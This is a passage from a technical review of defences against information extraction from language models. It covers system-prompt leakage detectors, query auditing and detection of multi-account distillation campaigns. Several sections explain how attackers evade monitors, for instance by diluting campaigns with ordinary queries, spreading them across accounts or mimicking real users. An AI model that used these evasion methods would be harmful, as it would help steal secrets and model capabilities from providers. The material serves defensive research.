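The paper includes a mechanism that meets the single-interaction limit, ε. It returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise, where t is ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing possible interaction. Suppose that interaction reveals the whole code and the provider allows 3 bits over 100 interactions, so ε is 0.03 bits. Then t is about 0.1%, and honest users get answers to about one in a thousand of the queries the mechanism covers.

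The cap is also weaker than it sounds because it limits only an average. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of returning the entire code, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting it. If the provider counts interactions per account, an attacker with ten accounts can make 1,000 attempts, which raises the chance to about 63%. The 100 private answers in the table above gave an attacker at most a 0.002% chance, although their limit in bits was only about a quarter of this cap.

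Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on usefulness that applies to any mechanism of this kind. Let X be what an honest user wants to know, T the answer to the harmful question and Y the model's answer. Then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(T; Y) + H(X | T)

because whatever Y reveals about X is either information about T or something T leaves open. Censorship limits the harmful part of I(T; Y) to ε. The honest user can therefore learn at most ε, plus whatever makes harmless answers to the question more believable, plus H(X | T).

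If a safety researcher and an attacker need the same fact, H(X | T) is zero and the researcher loses almost as much as the attacker. The theorem implies no loss if the honest user wants a soup recipe, because H(X | T) is then the user's whole uncertainty about the recipe. So the claim that censorship inevitably reduces usefulness holds where honest and harmful interests overlap. The random mechanism reduces usefulness further, because it also withholds unrelated answers. A provider would also struggle to set t, since this requires knowing the most that any single query could leak to any attacker.

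### Secrets that expire

A provider can replace a secret before an attacker has assembled it. If the new secret is unrelated to the old one, what the attacker learned about the old one becomes useless. An attacker who gets at most ℓ bits per query and r queries between replacements can't complete the extraction as long as r × ℓ is less than the secret's entropy.

Making secrets expire works especially well when the detector keeps evidence from earlier queries. Under the square-root law with a = 1, an attacker sending 1,640 queries a week extracts a 30-bit code in about four days. If the code changes daily, the attacker can send only 234 queries for each one and gets about 15 of its 30 bits, which typically leaves about 25,000 candidates. But getting those 15 bits uses up all the detection risk the attacker will accept, and the detector keeps the evidence after the code changes. An attacker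 who continues for a year at the same total risk gets only about 0.8 bits of each day's code.

An attacker can weaken this protection by using more accounts. Two accounts can collect 30 bits in a day if the detector judges each account separately, but the attacker needs four accounts to collect as much if the detector pools their evidence.

Changing the code inconveniences honest users, since every person and program that uses it needs the new one in time. Many targets can't expire. A planned takeover stays confidential until the company announces it, and harmful know-how stays harmful. Stolen weights also keep working, although Rinberg and colleagues note that a model may have lost its value by the time a very slow leak is complete.

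Balashov and colleagues suggest that the assistant should forget highly sensitive context after a few turns. Forgetting slows the attack, but the secret stays the same and the attacker still has the earlier answers. It can also make slow attacks harder to spot if the provider's detector loses the same history.

### Keeping the data away from the model

If the model never receives the code, and nothing it does receive depends on the code, its answers leak zero bits no matter how many queries an attacker sends. An assistant can come close to this by retrieving only files that the user has permission to read. Users with permission keep their access, and an attacker gains from using several accounts only if one of them has permission or if each can read a different part of the secret.

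Balashov and colleagues also tried giving the model only descriptions of documents, such as their length and topic. The model could still answer some general questions, but it failed on questions about the documents' contents, even for people entitled to know them. Descriptions can also leak information. A file name that mentions a merger reveals something important even if nobody can open the file.

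Data that depends on the secret is a harder problem. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a study of access control in databases, warns that answering only from non-sensitive data can still let someone infer sensitive data. In the office example, a colleague's unprotected code would reveal the three digits that begin every code in the department. To withhold a secret completely, the provider also has to withhold whatever would help someone infer it, and honest users may need that information for other reasons.

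Withholding data also fails if the model memorised it in training. It doesn't prevent distillation either, because the attacker wants the same abilities that customers pay for.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

A provider might instead let the model see the secret and refuse only the queries that would reveal too much. Researchers who study statistical databases call this query auditing. An auditor denies a new query if its answer, combined with the answers already given, would reveal one person's data.

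Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have different salaries, and someone learns that the highest is 100,000. The person then asks for the higher of Ann's and Ben's. If that is also 100,000, the auditor can answer without revealing whose salary it is. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that Carla earns 100,000, so the auditor refuses, but the refusal reveals the same thing. If each was equally likely to earn the most, the auditor's decision alone leaks an average of 0.92 bits about who does.

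*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014) proposes simulatable auditing as a remedy for the problem in its title. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the test is whether someone who knows only the queries and the earlier answers could reproduce the auditor's decision. If so, the decision can't reveal anything new. In the salary example, such an auditor has to refuse whenever Carla might earn the most, whether or not she does. Two times out of three, an honest user then gets no answer to a question that would have been harmless.

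Another approach, described in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, allows refusals to reveal information, but calculates what each one reveals and includes it when judging later queries. This works for sums, maxima and similar calculations, where the auditor can work out exactly which data remain possible. Nobody can yet do the same for free text from a language model.

Either auditor has to combine the histories of all accounts. Otherwise one account could ask about all three salaries and another about Ann's and Ben's. But with a shared history, the auditor may refuse an honest user because of something a stranger asked.

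Output filters for language models can have the same flaw. Balashov and colleagues built one that compares any nine-digit number in an answer with a database of sensitive codes, and replaces any match or sends it for review. If the user notices, the intervention confirms that the number is a real code. A filter that removed every nine-digit number would not reveal which ones are codes, but it would remove order numbers and phone numbers that honest users need.

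Detectors that look only at queries don't have this flaw, because their flags can't reveal the code unless the queries already contain that information.

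## How should leakage and detection be measured together?

A study of extraction has to measure the attacker's gain and the chance of detection in the same experiment. An attack that could extract the whole nine-digit code is harmless if the detector stops it at the first query, and a detector can miss most queries without harm if those queries leak nothing.

### One curve instead of two numbers

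Suppose a detector gives each account a suspicion score. Honest accounts' scores follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each bit an attacker extracts raises the attacker's score by 0.1. The provider can set the threshold to flag either 1% or 5% of honest accounts.

| Bits extracted | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
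| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 20 | 37% | 64% |
| 30 | 75% | 91% |

Each column gives a curve of gain against detection. An attacker who accepts a 10% risk of detection can extract about 10 bits at the first threshold but fewer than 4 at the second. Both columns use the same detector, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate.

Researchers can plot the attacker's gain only if they know the true value of the target. For example, they can plant a random code in the assistant's files and compare it with what the attacker recovers. The measure should also count partial success. Balashov and colleagues report that their defences prevented complete extraction in more than 95% of attack dialogues, but by that standard an attacker who recovers eight digits of a nine-digit secret has failed.

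The attacker in the experiment also has to adapt. A curve based on fixed attacks shows only what those attacks achieve, and a better attacker may extract more at the same detection rate. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), a paper on fooling classifiers through repeated queries, concludes that researchers can reliably measure the trade-off in a detector with memory only if the attacker adapts properly.

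### What the attacker holds when first caught

A single detection rate doesn't show when detection happens. Suppose one detector catches 99% of attackers, but only after 200 queries, while another catches only 60%, but always within five queries. If each answer is a new hint worth 0.19 bits, an attacker needs at least 158 queries to get the whole code. Nearly every attacker could therefore have the code before the first detector catches them, whereas the second stops 60% of attackers while they hold less than one bit. The second detector protects the code better, despite its much lower detection rate.

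The amount an attacker has gained by first detection captures this difference, and Khilar uses it to compare distillation campaigns. A study should also report how many attackers the detector never catches and how much they gain. Late detection still has some value if the provider can replace the secret.

The first alarm during a campaign may also have nothing to do with the campaign. In Khilar's final test period, weekly monitoring produced at least one alarm within 16 weeks about a quarter of the time, even without a campaign. If the first alarm comes in week ten, the attacker's gain by then may therefore be a poor measure of the detector, so researchers need to run the same monitor on attack-free traffic for just as long.

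### Why a low estimate doesn't prove safety

Measuring gain in bits is easy for a planted code, but much harder for free text. Researchers often train a neural network to estimate mutual information instead. One common method relies on an inequality that holds for any function f of the secret and the answer:

I(S; O) ≥ E[f(S, O)] − ln E[exp f(S′, O)]

Here S′ is a random secret unrelated to the answer, and the result is in nats. The network searches for the f that maximizes the right-hand side. The best f gives the exact leakage, and any other f gives a lower bound.

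A result near zero can therefore mean that the answers leak nothing or that the network failed to find the leak. Suppose the assistant prints the code in encrypted form and the attacker has the key. The attacker gets all 29.9 bits from the answer, but the network's estimate will probably be close to zero because the digits look random without the key.

Kaneko and Baldwin use three estimators of this kind, take the highest result and call it conservative. A lower bound is conservative for showing that a leak exists, but not for showing that a system is safe, because it can understate the leakage. If the true leakage is 0.1 bits per query and the estimate is 0.01, a provider might allow 1,000 queries, believing they can leak at most 10 bits. The real ceiling would be 100 bits, more than three times the entropy of the code.

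The highest of three estimates may not be a lower bound on the true leakage. The inequality holds for exact averages, but the network's estimates use averages over a sample. If the true leakage is zero and the three estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 bits, the highest will be about 0.0085 bits too high on average.

One of the three estimators, InfoNCE, tests whether the network can pick out the true pair of secret and answer from a batch, so its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6 bits for batches of 64. This limit doesn't matter for Kaneko and Baldwin's yes-or-no target, but with a nine-digit code the estimate would miss most of the leakage.

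Like a learned estimate, the result of an attack can understate leakage. If one attacker recovers 5 bits, a more skilled attacker might recover more from the same answers. To certify safety, a provider needs an upper limit on leakage that follows from how the system works. Differentially private answers with a stop rule can provide one, as can a model that never receives the secret.

### When attackers are rare

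Suppose a campaign runs 50 of a service's 100,000 accounts, and the provider's detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector flags 45 of the campaign's accounts and about 1,000 of the 99,950 honest ones, so only about 4.3% of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.045%.

Experiments can hide this problem if attackers make up too large a share of the accounts. Khilar's campaigns also had 50 accounts, but these were 14% to 50% of all accounts, depending on the test. At 14%, about 94% of the flags from the detector in this example would be correct.

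A second check can help if the two checks make independent errors. With the same two rates, it would leave about 40 campaign accounts and 10 honest ones flagged, so 80% of the flags would be correct. But a team that benchmarks a model from several accounts may look suspicious to both checks.

The false-alarm rate is hard to establish without real traffic. Khilar used the early weeks of a chat log to set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate, but those thresholds produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign. Researchers can't fix this by shuffling users' queries to create more test data, because shuffling removes the coincidences, such as shared homework, that cause many false alarms. Khilar therefore compares each week with whole past weeks.

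*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which tests detectors based on the timing of requests, also recommends using real past traffic rather than reshuffled traffic. In a scan of 5,528 groups in a public chat log, thresholds set from an artificial baseline allowed too many false alarms. The log has no timestamps for users' messages, so the researchers estimated when each request began. A full test of timing detectors requires start and end times, which usually only providers have.

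A large number of tests can also create false confidence. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 test windows, which would put its false-alarm rate below about 0.3% if the windows were independent. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and users in the same week tend to react to the same events. If each week counts as one observation, the rate could be as high as 12%.

### The trade-off in detectors with memory

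Many detectors with memory store past queries and flag any new query that is too similar to one of them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how detection and false alarms depend on each other in such systems. The attacker in this paper tries to fool an image classifier and sends it many slightly altered copies of one image to learn which changes affect its output.

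In their simplest model, an image is a list of d numbers. The detector rounds each number to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the rounded list matches an earlier one. Each honest image belongs to its own rounded list, and the false-alarm rate α is the chance that random variation moves the image to another. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to every number. According to the first theorem, the detection rate for an altered image is at most

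1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1 − α)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The bound is true but much weaker than it needs to be. The expression in brackets is the chance that the noise changes one number by more than half a unit, so its d-th power is the chance that the noise changes all of them by that much. But a single such change is enough to produce a different rounded list. The proof asks for the chance of at least one change, which gives

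1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d] × (1 − α)

With ten numbers, noise of β = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the published bound allows a detection rate of 99.999%, while the corrected bound allows only 3%. If the attacker halves the noise to β = 0.25, the corrected bound rises to 63%. Altered copies can therefore be easier to detect when they are closer to the original.

A second theorem covers detectors that compare images by distance. It assumes that the detector's measure of distance stays within fixed factors, K_L and K_U, of the actual distance between images. The detection rate is then at most the chance that the noise has a total length below

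(K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α)

where M is the average distance between ordinary images. The proof is sound, but the theorem says little about the false-alarm rates that providers care about. Reducing α from 1% to 0.1% shortens this length by less than 1%. With many numbers per image, the bound also stays near 100% unless the altered copies differ from the original about as much as unrelated images differ from each other.

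In this theorem, α is the chance that one pair of honest images looks too similar, but a detector compares each new query with many old ones. If α is 0.1% and the detector has stored 1,000 queries, it would flag 63% of honest queries, assuming the comparisons are independent.

Hooda and colleagues also tested two existing detectors on two collections of images. Across all thresholds, higher detection rates came with more false alarms. More widely spread queries were harder to detect, but they gave the attacker less useful information about how to change the image, so lowering the detection rate this way also reduced the attacker's gain.

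The theorem meant to explain this loss of information is false as stated. The quantity it describes shrinks to zero as the noise does, but under the theorem it would almost certainly stay close to a fixed positive value when there is very little noise. The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off, although they involve only images.

### A detector for private documents

The detector that Balashov and colleagues built for their office assistant checks how unusual each query is, how similar successive queries are, and whether they contain phrases common in known attacks. It also checks whether the answers are refusals or quote internal documents unprompted. The researchers compared it with simple rules triggered by certain keywords or by many refusals.

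| Method | Detection rate at 10% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rules | 60% | 40% |
| Trained detector | 90% | 75% |

The introduction claims 96% detection at a 5% false alarm rate, but the table gives only 90% at 10%. Allowing more false alarms never lowers the detection rate, so these figures can't describe the same detector on the same data. The paper mentions that adding another team's method slightly improved detection of some attacks, but a slight improvement doesn't explain a rise from 75% to 96%.

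Because even the harmless conversations in the test were synthetic, the false-alarm rates may not hold for real employees.

The paper also doesn't relate detection to how much the attacker gains. It lacks both the section that should report the bits leaked per query and the promised comparison of fast and slow attacks. Its only curve of leakage over time is an illustration. According to the introduction, a table gives each defence's detection and false-alarm rates, but the table describes the defences only in words.

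### A detector for system prompts

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a joint measurement. Its system, AdvGuard, first uses a trained classifier to check each query alone. It then looks for patterns across a session by linking each query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. A statistical test picks out unusually large or tightly linked groups of queries, and a second classifier labels the pattern of links as extraction or ordinary follow-up questions. If the label is extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

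The researchers mixed queries from four published attacks into five collections of ordinary single questions and tasks, with one attack query for every nine ordinary ones. AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of the attack queries, with false-alarm rates of up to 3.4%. On one of the attacks, LeakAgent, two existing detectors that judge each query alone caught only about 35% and 72%. When the researchers left one attack out of the training data and tested on it, AdvGuard's detection rate averaged 99.98%, with no false alarms. Each of these tests had about 1,000 harmless cases, so a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% is still plausible.

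Tests on conversations show how much the results depend on the traffic:

| Stage of AdvGuard | Detection rate | False-alarm rate on WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query-level classifier alone | 69% | 18.3% |
| With the statistical test | 100% | 6.7% |
| With the session-level classifier | 100% | 3.2% |

WildChat is a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. In a separate test with single questions and mostly overt attacks, the same query-level classifier detected at least 95% of attacks with at most 1.2% false alarms. A provider that relied on that test would expect far too much from the classifier.

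The false-alarm rates in the last column are hard to reconcile with the design. If the query-level classifier can block a query by itself, adding stages can't reduce its false alarms. The lower rates may leave out queries that that classifier would have blocked, in which case they don't describe the whole system.

Some of the summary scores don't fit the stated mix of queries either. Nayan and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. In one test with mathematics questions, AdvGuard detected 99.95% of attack queries at a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. With nine ordinary queries per attack query, those rates give an F1 score of 87%. The paper reports 98%, which would fit roughly equal numbers of attack and ordinary queries. If one query in a thousand were an attack, about 3% of flags would be correct at the same rates.

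To measure the attacker's gain, the researchers placed AdvGuard between two of the attacks and four language models. They used known system prompts so they could compare the recovered text with the original. They also tested PromptKeeper, which examines the model's answers and can use the system prompt.

| Measure of leakage | No defence | AdvGuard | PromptKeeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy recovered | 73–95% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
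| Output contains the full prompt | 74–98% | 1–9% | 0–3% |
| Text similarity (1 = identical) | 0.91–0.98 | 0.12–0.52 | 0.12–0.37 |

AdvGuard greatly reduced leakage without seeing the system prompt or the answers. The attacks could respond to refusals but weren't designed to evade this detector, so an attacker who targeted it might extract more. The models were also old, released between 2019 and 2024.

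The highest similarity with AdvGuard, 0.52, is well below the 0.80 that Kaneko and Baldwin require for successful extraction, but it may still represent a substantial partial leak. The low scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an attacker could score by guessing. The system prompts came from a public collection in which many begin with the same words, so a guess based on that pattern would have some similarity to the original. The collection might even have been in a model's training data.

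These experiments still don't give a complete curve. The detection rates come from recorded streams and the leakage figures from live attacks, with no false-alarm rate for the live tests. The results also don't show how much an attacker had recovered when AdvGuard first blocked the session. Its session-level stage starts only after about 30 related queries. If such a detector protected the nine-digit code, 30 truthful yes-or-no answers could reveal the whole code unless the query-level classifier intervened.

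The test conversations average between 4 and 13 turns, so most would end before the session-level stage begins. But the test streams combine thousands of queries from many conversations, while in deployment AdvGuard would monitor only one session at a time. AdvGuard also clears its memory periodically, for example every 24 hours, and Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who coordinate several accounts.

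## What has been measured when a model is copied through many accounts?

Coordinated accounts matter most for distillation, because copying a model's abilities takes far more queries than one account can send without standing out. AI companies and the US government described such distillation campaigns in 2026, and Khilar's October preprint that year measures how well a provider can detect them from queries alone.

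### Campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million answers from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 answers per account. MiniMax allegedly collected over 13 million of the answers, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

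Anthropic linked the accounts mostly through evidence outside the queries, such as IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. The queries also provided evidence, because many accounts sent variations of the same request, all aimed at one narrow ability.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September. It accuses seven companies and gives query volumes for five. The values in the last column are only a rough guide because they were calculated by dividing the reported figures.

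| Company | Period in 2026 | Queries | Accounts mentioned | Queries per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 3,500 at the peak | up to 860 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 during ten days of relaying | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | not given | unknown |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 during ten days | 280 or more |
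| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

An account that sends six queries a day is harder to notice on its own than one that sends 860. Moonshot's six daily queries per account were requests from its own customers, which it allegedly forwarded to Claude so that it could give the customers Claude's answers.

Anthropic credits metadata and signs of irregular activity with exposing the proxy services, which resell access to Claude through large pools of accounts. It also describes a fixed prompt in every request from Alibaba's accounts. Khilar writes that this prompt linked the accounts, but Anthropic doesn't say that it found them this way. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the account counts can't be fully separated by company.

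Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to Khilar. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies name six companies and, according to MeriTalk, accuse them of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

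These are all allegations by companies that sell the copied models or by their government. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic's two reports include no false-alarm rates and no logs that an outsider could check. They cover only the campaigns Anthropic found, so they can't show how many it missed.

### Why judging one account at a time fails

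Khilar notes that most deployed defences against model copying examine each account separately and flag those whose queries look unusual. To test this approach, Khilar divided about 1,640 queries a week among 50 accounts, so that each account sent as many as a typical honest user.

A test of individual accounts detected these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. So did Higher Criticism, which looks for a slight excess of mildly unusual accounts, and Fraudar, which looks for groups of accounts that share topics unusually densely. All three raised false alarms more often than that, in 3% to 8% of attack-free tests. (Khilar counted a detection only if the alarm went off with the campaign and stayed silent without it.)

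These tests fail because the most unusual account each week usually belongs to an honest person, such as a student who asks only about chemistry homework. Khilar also trained a classifier to recognise text from training datasets, but every week the accounts that most resembled a dataset belonged to honest users. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging these users also misses the attacker's accounts.

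### How to find accounts that move together

Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts. Khilar tested it on data from WildChat, treating each internet address as an account. Khilar designed the monitor using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, with the last 24 weeks as test weeks, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not influenced any decision. Khilar also recorded 184 predictions before running the experiments and published them all, including the 74 that failed.

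The monitor first turns each query x into a list of numbers, φ(x), such that queries on similar topics get similar lists. For each account it then computes the sum

ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−iω·φ(x))

over the account's queries, for many randomly chosen ω. Each term is a point on a circle. If an account keeps returning to one topic, its points lie close together and the sum is large. If its topics vary, the points are scattered and mostly cancel.

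Next, the monitor subtracts what the same number of ordinary queries from the previous four weeks would produce, and rescales the result so that popular topics don't look suspicious. Each account then has a vector that shows how far its queries deviate from ordinary traffic and in which direction.

The dot product of two accounts' vectors is large if both deviate strongly in the same direction. The monitor builds a matrix of these products for all pairs and computes its leading eigenvector, which gives the most weight to accounts that share the strongest common direction. The smallest group of accounts with half of the total weight becomes the suspect group. It scores high if its queries concentrate on a broad topic but few are nearly identical. Honest groups that share a template often send many near-identical queries.

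The first version of the monitor could miss attackers who diluted their campaign with ordinary queries. In a simplified example, 50 attacking accounts each deviate by 1 unit in the same direction. The strength of that direction, its eigenvalue, is 50 × 1², or 50. An honest user who deviates by 6 units in another direction has an eigenvalue of 6², or 36, so the monitor picks the attackers. If half of the campaign's queries are ordinary, each attacking account deviates by only half a unit, the eigenvalue falls to 50 × 0.5², or 12.5, and the monitor picks the honest user.

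Khilar's best detector, hollowed selection, removes each account's product with itself from the matrix and rescales every vector to length 1. In the example, the attackers' eigenvalue is then 49 with or without dilution, and the honest user's is 0. Real accounts also vary at random, so dilution still weakens the common direction, but far less than before.

### The benign-coordination barrier

Honest users move together too, so a monitor that looks for coordinated groups will always find some. The question is how strongly the most conspicuous honest group stands out. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. For a service with A accounts and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the barrier B is the lowest level for which

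Pr(highest score of any honest group in a week > B) ≤ α

A monitor that keeps to this false-alarm rate must set its threshold at B or above, so it detects only campaigns that score higher than B.

Khilar concedes that this is little more than the definition of a threshold. But the barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider knows what to measure and can estimate the barrier without having seen an attack. If honest groups sometimes behave exactly like the campaign, no threshold helps, as the earlier bound of α/π implied.

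A single group of honest users can hide a campaign. In a simulation with 100 users of an image classifier, tests for concentrated queries detected every campaign at first, but detected none once each test window contained one tight cluster of honest users. The honest clusters' queries were 83 to 159 times as concentrated as independent queries would be, compared with 26 to 30 times for the attacks.

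In theory, more honest groups raise the barrier further. If a service has ν such groups a week and their scores are independent, a campaign must outrank all but a fraction α/ν of them. With α at 1%, this means beating 99% of honest groups if there is one a week, and 99.99% if there are a hundred. But when Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks of the chat logs into populations of 250 to 10,000, the threshold stayed between about 3.0 and 4.4 with no upward trend. Pooling removes most of the coordination that happens within a single week, though, so the real barrier may well grow with the size of a service.

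The barrier can also change over time. Khilar measured coordination as the ratio of the leading eigenvalue to its value after reshuffling queries among accounts. This ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. A provider that measured its barrier once and relied on that measurement for a year could be badly wrong.

### What the monitor caught

The table shows results from the 17 later weeks. The plain campaign sent only generated mathematics problems, and half of the diluted campaign's queries were ordinary. The ranges cover different ways of converting queries into numbers and different population sizes. The third detector works like hollowed selection but scores up to 20 groups instead of one.

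| What happened that week | First version | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain campaign | 86–90% | 100% | 97–100% |
| Diluted campaign | 0% | 50–96% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 3–4% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark test from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark test from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.0–1.8% | 0.3–1.9% | 0–2.5% |

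Hollowed selection was the only one of the three that still caught diluted campaigns. Scoring 20 groups backfired because the highest of 20 honest scores is usually higher than a single honest score, which raises the threshold. Detection of plain campaigns succeeded in all 17 weeks, but that result is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 84%.

The results also depend heavily on the subject. In the development weeks, the first version caught 93% of campaigns that sent mathematics problems and 62% of those that sent programming tasks, but only 1% of those that sent a broad mixture of instructions. A campaign to copy a model's general abilities might look more like the broad mixture.

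Khilar designed the score to recognise machine-generated training data, but in the experiments its first version caught mathematics questions written by people more often than generated ones (94% against 79%). The score detects a group of accounts that concentrates on a topic rare in ordinary traffic. A customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts does the same, and hollowed selection flagged that customer every time. An alarm therefore gives a provider reason to look more closely, but banning an account on that basis alone would be unfair.

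When the first version raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts in the suspect group belonged to the attacker. But the group included only about 6 to 16 of the campaign's 50 accounts (12% to 31%), so a provider that banned the whole group would leave at least 34 running.

The monitor works much better when other evidence has already exposed part of a campaign. Starting with 30% of the attacker's accounts, Khilar added the 50 accounts whose vectors were most similar to theirs, which recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000. Khilar assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, which it wouldn't. Expanding from known accounts may still be the most practical use of the method, because providers such as Anthropic already start from metadata.

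### The price of staying hidden

To measure what an attacker gains, Khilar trained small models, called students, on the queries and answers that each campaign would have collected, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main student, SmolLM2-360M, solved 3.5% of the problems before this training.

| Campaign | Gain from 1,000 queries | Gain from 3,000 queries | Gain from 10,000 queries |
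| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 7.5 points | 10.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Diluted | 3.9 points | 7.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Least detectable | not tested | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |

The ordinary queries in a diluted campaign barely improved the student model, so diluting wasted roughly half of the attacker's queries. A diluted campaign would need a little over 6,000 queries, instead of 3,000, to gain 10.4 points.

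Evading every detector reduced the gain much more. The least detectable campaign consisted of real users' queries, half of them about mathematics. It did no better with 10,000 queries than with 3,000, probably because Khilar had only 2,933 suitable mathematics queries and had to repeat them. The most successful hidden campaign used problems that a language model had rewritten in the style of real users. It gained 4.4 points from 3,000 queries, 42% of the plain campaign's gain. A shortage of problems limited this campaign too, because the selection contained only 151 distinct ones. A company that relays its own customers' requests doesn't have this shortage.

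When the student model already had the skill, avoiding detection didn't reduce what it gained. Qwen2.5-0.5B could solve about a third of the problems before training, and it gained 9.8 points from just 100 mathematics queries. Sending 900 queries added nothing, diluting the campaign didn't reduce the gain, and natural-looking questions worked about as well. Khilar's explanation is that this student could already do the mathematics and only had to learn how to present its answers, for which a hundred examples were enough. Spread over 50 accounts, 100 queries are two per account, too few for any monitor to find a pattern. But such an attacker takes little of value, because examples of the right format are easy to find elsewhere.

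The companies accused of distillation have capable models of their own, and neither student is a good stand-in for those models, which may already have much of the skill in question but lack the hardest parts. Anthropic says that in its own research it found significant gains from fewer answers than the reported campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

A comparison at equal numbers of queries also makes stealth look more necessary than it is. The plain campaign had gained 8.8 points after one week and 1,640 queries, when the monitor typically raised its first alarm. That was twice as much as the best hidden campaign gained. Banning the accounts at that point protects the provider only if the attacker can't continue with new ones. Anthropic reports that proxy services replace banned accounts, and that Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool after losing nearly 5,000 accounts. An attacker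 who can replace accounts cheaply could do better by getting caught every week than by hiding.

### How far the results reach

Khilar is an independent researcher working alone, and nobody else has repeated the experiments yet. The data come from people chatting with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, but the reported campaigns mostly targeted programming and work by AI agents. An internet address is also a poor proxy for an account, since many people in an office or university may share one.

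The estimates of how much an attacker loses by avoiding detection come from one small student model, one test and two training runs per campaign. The test had 400 problems, so the least detectable campaign's gain of 2.2 points is about nine extra problems, some of which may be luck. The answers also came from different sources. The plain campaign's students learned from answers in a dataset, while the least detectable campaign's learned from ChatGPT's recorded replies to real users, so part of the 79% loss may be due to answers that suited the test less well. The campaign with rewritten problems kept the dataset's answers, which makes its 58% loss the safer estimate.

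The most serious limitation for a real provider is the attacker's share of accounts, which was 14% to 50% in the main experiments. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near 1%. A campaign with 5,000 accounts makes up only 2.5% of a service with 200,000 active accounts, and large providers have far more.

The table shows the results for the pooled populations as the same 50 accounts became a smaller share of the total. Khilar set the thresholds here using the attack-free test data, which a provider wouldn't have.

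| Accounts in total | Attacker's share | Campaigns detected by the first version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

When Khilar gave the monitor the list of the attacker's accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every size. The campaign still stood out as a group, but without this information the monitor picked other groups first. When the monitor scored up to 20 groups, it detected at least 93% of plain campaigns, even among 10,000 accounts. But with thresholds that a provider could set in practice, the false-alarm rate rose to 5%, and the monitor caught at most 10% of diluted campaigns.

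A provider can't avoid the problem by checking its customers in small groups. If each group contains only one of the attacker's accounts, no group shows any coordination. Every detector failed in all 352 tests of this kind.

The monitor also depends on clean historical data, because it uses past weeks to define ordinary traffic. When those weeks already contained a growing campaign, the detection rate of hollowed selection fell from 98% to 32%, and those of two other detectors fell almost to zero. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate is the 99th percentile of past scores, so once campaigns make up more than 1% of the history, their scores determine the threshold. This is a realistic danger for a provider that starts monitoring now, since the US agencies date the campaigns back to 2024. In the development weeks, using an older reference period raised the first version's detection rate from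 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5%.

### Leading the attacker astray

A provider can also respond to suspicion by changing what the attacker receives. The honeypot in *Let Them Steal* is meant to use up suspected attackers' queries by giving them true but useless information. For a medical service, this includes descriptions of obsolete theories such as the four humours.

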